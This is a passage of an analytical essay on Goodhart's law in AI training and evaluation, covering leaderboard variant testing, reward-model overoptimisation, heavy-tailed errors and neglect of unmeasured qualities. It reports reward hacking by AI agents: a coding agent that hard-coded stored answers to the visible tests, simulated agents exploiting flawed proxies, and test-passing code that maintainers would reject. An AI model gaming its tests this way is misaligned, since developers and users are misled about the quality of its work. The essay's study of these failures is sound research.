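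Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. They do, and a gap of 17 points is unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 20. But at that level of noise, a company that entered one model twice and kept the higher score would still gain about 6 points on average without improving the model.

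The larger dispute was over how much a company gains by testing many variants. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper still gives an earlier figure of about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

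Separating luck from quality removes much of this disagreement. If all 50 variants are equally good, their scores differ only by noise, which has a standard deviation of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The winner's score is then about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 because they use an approximation that slightly overestimates the effect.

If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner scores about 47 points above the average variant. Singh and colleagues put this gap at about 56 points and count all of it as bias. But λ is 0.91 here, so about 43 of the 47 points are real and 4 are luck. LMArena has a fair point that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That search benefits people choosing a chatbot, but anyone who wants to know which company has the better methods may be misled, because a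 company with weaker models on average can win by testing more of them.

The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, whereas Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models. Arena now sells evaluations to AI companies, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

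LMArena has since changed its rules. In May 2025 it began marking a score as provisional if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The mark stayed until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drop the threshold of 10. Any model that was first tested anonymously is now marked preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", with no number given. Companies may still test many variants and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on variants, suggesting three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

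Collecting fresh votes is the right way to correct for luck, if there are enough of them. If the old votes stay in the average, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones reduces an overstatement of 14 points to about 9. Discarding the old votes would remove the overstatement entirely.

Collecting more votes will not correct a difference between what Arena's visitors prefer and what other users need. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). To test how far such tailoring can go, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts judged by a language model, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test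 of general knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

LMArena points out that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the result may not carry over to the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models may not hold once developers train for the test. Many of Arena's visitors are software developers, and the extra wins could also be real improvements at answering the sort of question they ask, although the model did no better on MMLU.

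## When more optimisation makes the real result worse

When a score's errors follow a bell curve, the top-scoring candidate is worse than its score suggests, but trying more candidates still produces a better winner. In extremal failure, trying more candidates can produce a worse winner, because the search picks extraordinary candidates and people have checked the score only on ordinary ones.

### One candidate in 100

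Suppose 99 candidates in 100 are honest. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their score equals their true quality. The other 1 in 100 exploit a loophole, for example by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Each of these scores 10 but has a true quality of −1.

Under best-of-n, an exploit wins if the batch contains one, because an honest 10 is practically impossible. The chance of a batch without exploits is 0.99ⁿ. Writing aₙ for the expected quality of the best of n honest candidates,

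expected quality of the winner = 0.99ⁿ × aₙ − (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| Candidates | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 99% | 10.0 | −1.0 |

True quality peaks at about 1.36 with 16 candidates. With more than about 130, the highest-scoring candidate is on average worse than one picked at random. The score keeps rising throughout, so nobody could find the turning point by watching the score alone.

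Checking the score beforehand might not help either. Someone who examines 50 random candidates by hand has a 61% chance of finding no exploits, in which case the score would match quality perfectly across the sample.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

Whether a loop ends up like this depends largely on the tails of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as the tails of financial returns do. Bell curves are light-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi define the cases by what happens to the expected goal among candidates above a threshold, as the threshold rises:

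| Case | Expected goal among top scorers | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, though the score stops separating the top candidates | Goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, with an independent, heavy-tailed discrepancy |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, with a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be largest when the goal is low |

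Two candidates with the same score m, one of quality 1 and the other of quality 0, show why the tails of the discrepancy distribution matter. The discrepancy between score and quality is m − 1 for the first and m for the second. The table shows how many times likelier the smaller discrepancy is under a standard normal distribution, an exponential distribution, and a power law whose density falls as the fourth power of the discrepancy.

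| Score | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 6.5 trillion | 2.7 | 1.1 |

If the errors in a score are normally distributed, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises. With power-law errors, it weakens towards zero, because an error of 30 is almost as common as one of 29.

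*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection on the score gets stronger, the expected goal first rises. It then stays level if the discrepancy between score and goal is exponential, but falls back to its average without selection if the discrepancy follows a power law. The paper calls the power-law case strong because score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Under the later definitions it is only weak, because the goal ends at its average, not its minimum.

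They also give a rule of thumb for power-law discrepancies: if score and goal have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is probably too strict in general. In their example where the goal also had a power-law tail, selection became counterproductive only at about the top one in four million.

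Dependence between the goal and the discrepancy can be worse than heavy tails alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit because the discrepancy has the heaviest tails for the worst candidates. Light tails don't guarantee safety either. If only mediocre candidates have noisy scores, they can fill the top places, and the expected goal levels off however hard the loop selects.

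These definitions describe a limit that real loops never reach. In the loophole example, every candidate that scores above 10 is honest, so there is no Goodhart effect by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions. But a loop would need to draw more than 10²³ candidates to benefit from this.

### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline with a model instead of human ratings, which would have been very expensive. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. Then they optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each of these proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

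They compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000.

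The gold scores rose and then fell along these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the original model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α sets the initial rise and β the decline, and both differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), although Gao and colleagues doubt that this curve holds very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

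The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

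Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal failure. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. They point out that independent, normally distributed noise alone could not have caused the fall.

The gold model is also the experiment's main limitation. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the gold model, but not how far the gold model's scores are from what people want. The two reward models may also share mistakes, which would hide some of the damage. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

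### What later work changed

The real result can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

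In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of data, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

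Their theory explains the slow growth. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws is on average no more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Allowing for answers that don't suit the prompt, they prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the limit on KL divergence and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Raising it faster adds nothing to the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

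The experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root specifically. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M. The gold standard is itself a model, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model on the scores.

Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models which reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a model trains against them. The survey also calls the eventual decline "a structural guarantee", which is too strong, because no decline occurs in the benign case.

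### Sudden drops in more capable agents

The true reward can fall suddenly as agents become more capable, without the smooth bend in Gao and colleagues' curves that might let a developer see the peak coming. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They then trained agents of increasing capability, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some threshold.

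In one case, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The goal included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small neural networks merged their cars, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which let the many cars already on the motorway keep moving. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the cars on the slip road never finished their journeys.

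The real result declines gradually when every agent finds a loophole by chance at a steady rate, as in the example with one exploit in 100. But tests on weaker agents won't reveal a loophole that only a capable agent can find or use.

Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks that Pan and colleagues checked, including some where the true reward fell. The motorway case was the exception. Its correlation was negative, so it is a poor illustration of how optimising a seemingly good proxy can make the real result worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small theoretical example of this problem, in which training on human feedback lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive.

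The count of five also depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the larger networks did reduce the patient's health risk, which was the proxy's purpose. They failed only when judged on minimising cost.

### Stopping early, staying close and asking several scorers

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means ending the search before true quality starts to fall. In the loophole example, the best stopping point is 16 candidates, but finding that point requires measuring the true quality of winners at several batch sizes.

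A KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. The trainer maximises the average score minus w times the KL divergence, where w sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/w) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the score is in the exponent, rare answers with enormous scores gain the most.

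This works badly in the loophole example. Raising the share of exploits from 1% to 50% takes 1.6 nats and adds 4.9 to the average score, whereas getting the same increase from better honest answers would take about 12 nats. For any w above 0.1, average true quality never rises above about 0.12, compared with 1.36 for best-of-16. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so raising the top answer's score from 5 to 10 doesn't change which answer it selects.

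Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it, and the penalty only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

Another remedy is an ensemble of reward models. A developer trains several and uses, say, the lowest of their scores, so that an exploit has to score highly on all of them. If nine in ten of the loopholes in the example work on only one model, the ensemble cuts the rate of successful exploits from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It then takes about 1,500 candidates, instead of 130, for the winner to become worse than a random candidate. Loopholes common to all the models remain, and models trained on the same data may share many. Eisenstein and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues,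 state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model.

To construct such a model, pick a very high score t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. That adds at least about c to the average score. The KL cost is approximately

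(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(score > t)].

Suppose the original chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and the optimised model raises it to c/t, with c = 10. With t = 1,000, a one-in-a-billion event now happens 1% of the time, and the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the event happens only once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by at least about 10 in both cases. With a standard normal distribution, the divergence would instead grow with t, to about 5,000 nats at t = 1,000.

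If true quality is light-tailed, a model this close to the original is hardly any better, whatever its score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though it means only that the optimisation failed to improve true quality. They also prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

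The failure theorem shows that bad models exist, but training may not find them. A developer can rule them out by capping the reward, although a cap causes other errors when the goal itself has extreme values. Capped rewards for a stock-trading program, for instance, would penalise a huge loss no more than a large one.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from the original model by 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Both models' scores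 therefore seem to be light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that their errors are too. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the models are small by current standards.

If errors are light-tailed, the fall in the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that the errors are not independent of quality, and the answers that a reward model overrates most may also tend to be bad ones, as with padding. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

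### A proof about very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy would have to contain to be safe when an extremely capable agent optimises it. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. In their setup, true rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best average result from an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best average result when a supremely capable agent maximises an objective that contains no information about those wishes. They have in mind settings where V̄ is close to zero, because such an agent would rearrange the world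 for an arbitrary purpose, and V₀ is well above it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The agent knows its environment and perfectly maximises a proxy that the designer fixed in advance.
- How good an outcome is has nothing to do with whether the agent can bring it about.
- The rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next.

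Any proxy that avoids catastrophe must then satisfy

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with the stated probabilities, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the result behind V̄. The factor 1/p appears because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to rank a long list of fallbacks correctly, not just identify one safe outcome.

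For a coding agent that runs a power grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The terabyte figure assumes that safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits, and with p at one in a billion the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or less than 300 megabytes. Collecting that much information isn't obviously impossible, but it would still be hard, since a person's choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit and Aouad and colleagues' largest data set had 300,000 choices.

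The independence assumption is the easiest to dispute, because reward models are useful only to the extent that they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known groups with identical rewards, and argue that the list of fallbacks would stay long. They leave realistic generalisation to future work, along with whether the result applies to a model that stops learning before release.

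They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure gives a better result than V₀. This requires the agent to stay close, in KL divergence, to the best uninformed behaviour. It also requires that some of the options that look equally good to an uninformed agent turn out better than others. The theorem does not show how to find the right level of pressure.

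In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues did predict part of their curve, but they had a gold score to fit it to. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found support caution. Maier and colleagues also consider the strong case the plausible default. That is harder to accept, because not knowing how the discrepancy behaves doesn't show that it behaves badly.

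Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could keep correcting the proxy while the agent works. Gao and colleagues had estimated the possible benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve, which gives an extra gain of βd ln k if a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each and the same coefficients throughout. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. Experiments by Wolf and others fit this pattern, according to Wang and colleagues, because retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slowed overoptimisation but helped less with each round.

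## Neglect of whatever the score leaves out

A score can rise while the work gets worse even when the scorer makes no errors and nobody finds a loophole. Effort is limited, so an agent that puts more of it into the qualities the score measures has less left for the others.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom explained this neglect in employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which discusses a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

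In the model, the teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The employer pays a wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured work. If the test is exact, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured effort, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If both kinds are worth $1 a unit and d is ½, the best bonus is 50 cents. If d is 1, it is zero. If the two tasks support each other, so that d is −½, the bonus should be $1.50, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself. With a noisy test and a teacher who dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

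Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why contracts for home improvements rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. If careful work is essential and the homeowner can't measure it, the best contract in their model has no bonus. This result assumes that people are willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and to divide it among tasks as the employer asks. An optimisation loop has no exact equivalent of a fixed wage, because without a score it has nothing to select on, and the closest option is to optimise less.

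Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that paying people on a measure other than the employer's real objective generally gives them imperfect incentives, even if they don't mind risk. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by two separate properties, distortion and risk. A perfectly accurate test of basic skills would remove the risk that comes from noise, but it still wouldn't measure curiosity.

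### A hundred units of effort

Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable qualities of a piece of work, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The score measures one quality exactly and leaves out the other.

| Effort, measured / unmeasured | Measured quality (the score) | Unmeasured quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 4.47 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
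| 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 80 / 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 99 / 1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

A loop that starts with a 20/80 split of effort improves the work until the split is even, and then makes the work worse. The damage is greatest near the end, when the score has almost stopped rising. Moving the last unit of effort adds 0.05 to the score and takes 0.95 off the total.

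Every point of the score reflects real quality, unlike the points that an exploit earns. In the notation proxy = goal + discrepancy, the discrepancy is the negative of the unmeasured quality. The score therefore never exceeds the goal, and the gap between them closes only because the unmeasured quality disappears.

Greater ability can hide the neglect. A new agent with 200 units that puts everything into the measured quality reaches a total of 14.14, the same as an old, balanced agent with 100. Users who compare the two would see no decline, although the new agent could have reached 20.

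### How far the total can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when this kind of neglect leaves people arbitrarily badly off. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as the two qualities in the table, and give the agent a proxy that depends on only some of them. Their theorem has these conditions:

- More of any attribute is always better for the person, but also uses up more of a shared limit.
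- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and the agent pushes it as high as it can go.
- For any level of total value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is compact. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

If these conditions hold, optimisation eventually brings total value down to or below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The compactness condition is also necessary for this guarantee. The condition fails, for example, if the agent can keep swapping one attribute for another at a constant rate that leaves the person no worse off.

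Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which extends the square-root example to four attributes. The proxy includes only the first two. The attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the first two rise together and the other two fall together, the total climbs to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.14, when the omitted attributes reach zero.

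The total stops falling at zero if zero is the lowest possible value, and it stops at 10 in the table, so neither example shows the unlimited loss in the theorem. How large the loss can get depends on the last condition. There is a limit to how hard bad layout can make a report to read, but no obvious limit to the harm from a security flaw.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies can work. If the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when the total does. Alternatively, the person can keep changing the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the table, that means scoring whichever quality is lower. Small enough steps then improve the total, provided the agent never wastes resources. Without that assumption, the only policy safe in the worst case is to switch the agent off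 immediately.

Both remedies require someone to know what the proxy omits, and the second also requires them to score it when its turn comes. Designers often leave an attribute out because they can't measure it, as with community well-being in the example.

### A proof that neglect is unavoidable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of any optimised agent, not a bug that developers could fix. They aim to use only premises that no alignment researcher would deny: work has more than one dimension of quality, the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has, the agent responds to its evaluation, and resources are finite.

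The agent then behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

measured: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's true value, r is its weight in the score, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the score, rather than the true goal, drives the agent. The distortion index D is the agent's weight on the quality divided by w. If two qualities each have a w of 1, only one is measured, with an r of 1, and λ is ½, then D is 1 for the measured quality and ½ for the unmeasured one. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent's effort is proportional to the square of its weight, which gives the 80/20 split in the table.

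Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index. Wang and Huang prove that these qualities never get more effort than an ideal agent would give them and usually get less, so the total usually falls short of the ideal. This doesn't prove that optimising an agent makes its work worse. A loop that moves an agent from a 10/90 split of effort to 80/20 raises the total from 12.65 to 13.42, but the new split still counts as distorted.

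The premise of finite evaluation is also too weak for the proof, which needs some quality to have no influence on the score. If the work has two qualities and its grade is their sum, the grade has only one dimension, but an agent maximising it would still split its effort evenly. Wang and Huang consider a grader that judges the whole work and object that one number can control only one direction in the space of qualities, but one direction is enough if it is the right one. Most real scores probably do leave something out, but this doesn't follow from their being finite.

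Resources are finite, as the model assumes, but it also assumes that extra effort on a measured quality always raises the score. This isn't true of a test suite, which has a maximum score. Suppose the measured quality stops at 8, which takes 64 units of effort. The agent with λ = ½ puts the other 36 units into the unmeasured quality, for a total of 14. An agent driven only by the score has no reason to do this, and its total could be as low as 8.

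The most doubtful assumption is that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, so that work on one never helps another. Wang and Huang accept that overlap would reduce the neglect, but their claim that some neglect remains as long as the overlap is imperfect isn't always true. Suppose a fraction s of the effort spent on the measured quality also counts towards the unmeasured one, as when tidying code to make it pass a test also makes it easier to read.

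| Overlap s | Total with all effort on the score | Best possible total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 14.14 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 13.16 | 14.53 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 14.47 | 15.00 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 17.07 | 17.07 | 0% |

Once the overlap reaches about 38%, chasing the score is the best thing the agent can do. Holmstrom and Milgrom had allowed for this case, in which d is negative and the best bonus is large.

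Wang and Huang suggest that developers calculate the distortion index before releasing a model, taking r from the reward model and w from experts, though experts can't assign a value to a quality that nobody has thought of. An index matters only in comparison with the others, so Wang and Huang are wrong to treat 1 as the dividing line between too much effort and too little. If r is 0.9 in the two-quality example, the measured quality has an index of 0.95 and should get too little effort by their rule, but it gets 78 units when the ideal is 50.

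Their last claim concerns agents that use many tools. They assume that each of T tools adds at least one quality and that some fraction α of the pairs of tools adds another, such as whether one tool's output suits the next. The number of qualities is then at least T + αT(T − 1)/2. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero as T grows. With α = 0.1 and a budget for checking five qualities per tool, an evaluation covers at most 84% of the qualities of an agent with 100 tools and at most 10% for one with 1,000.

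Wang and Huang never prove that lower coverage means more harm, so their conclusion that the harm keeps growing doesn't follow. In their own model, lower coverage can mean less harm. When λ is ½ and all the values of w and r are 1, measuring one quality out of two loses 5% of the ideal total, while measuring one out of 100 loses only 0.5%, because the score draws effort towards a small part of the work. If r is 100, so that the score draws effort as strongly as all the true values together, the loss is about 80%. Counting tools also overstates the effort of checking, since a single realistic task that uses ten tools exercises 45 pairs of them.

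### Features tested alone and together

Coding agents often fail to make the parts of a program work together. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, as the specification required. They measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

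Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden ones varied widely, and weaker models did worse. One agent wrote a database program with separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

The gap was larger on bigger projects. For the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained little of the variation (R² = 0.21). Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap.

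A gap of this kind is not always due to neglect, since combining features may be harder than building them one by one. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. If the agents had been neglecting something they could do, the gap should have shrunk. On the database task it fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about 9 points. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, and on a C compiler it grew by 25 points. Some of what the researchers call reward hacking is therefore probably a lack of ability.

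Deliberate exploits were rare. The worst was a supposed C compiler that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

A clearer case of neglect is a 186,000-line compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had tested it against more than 900 valid C programs, and it passed 83.3% of Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests, half of which came from the same collection. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs. For example, it accepted a program that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters, which a compiler should reject. The developers' tests checked only that valid programs ran correctly, so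 the score did not depend on how the compiler handled invalid ones.

In an earlier study, which they include as an appendix, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to speed up individual operations on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the operation alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In 73.8% of cases, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. These figures include cases where training speed stayed the same, so they reflect wasted effort more often than damage.

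### Code that passes but would not be merged

Tests also leave out qualities that matter to the people who maintain the code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a program marks each proposed fix by running tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each fix into the project, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

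The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. After this correction, the models scored on average 24.2 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half the fixes that passed the tests. Without the correction, the difference is 34.9 points. The 68% baseline has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include.

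Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected some because they broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had also missed plain errors. An earlier METR post compared tests with human review of one model's work on 18 tasks, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Those tasks were much harder, with changes averaging over 500 lines instead of about 17, so the results aren't comparable.

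METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, had one attempt and no feedback. If that is right, the models could have written acceptable code, but nothing in the task led them to. The study doesn't test this, and it can't show that training on tests caused the neglect.

It is also out of date, since the newest of its five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it included only the leading models. A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better*, found that a flat line fitted the later merge rates better than a rising one and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year, but five models are far too few to support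 that conclusion.

### A more agreeable ChatGPT

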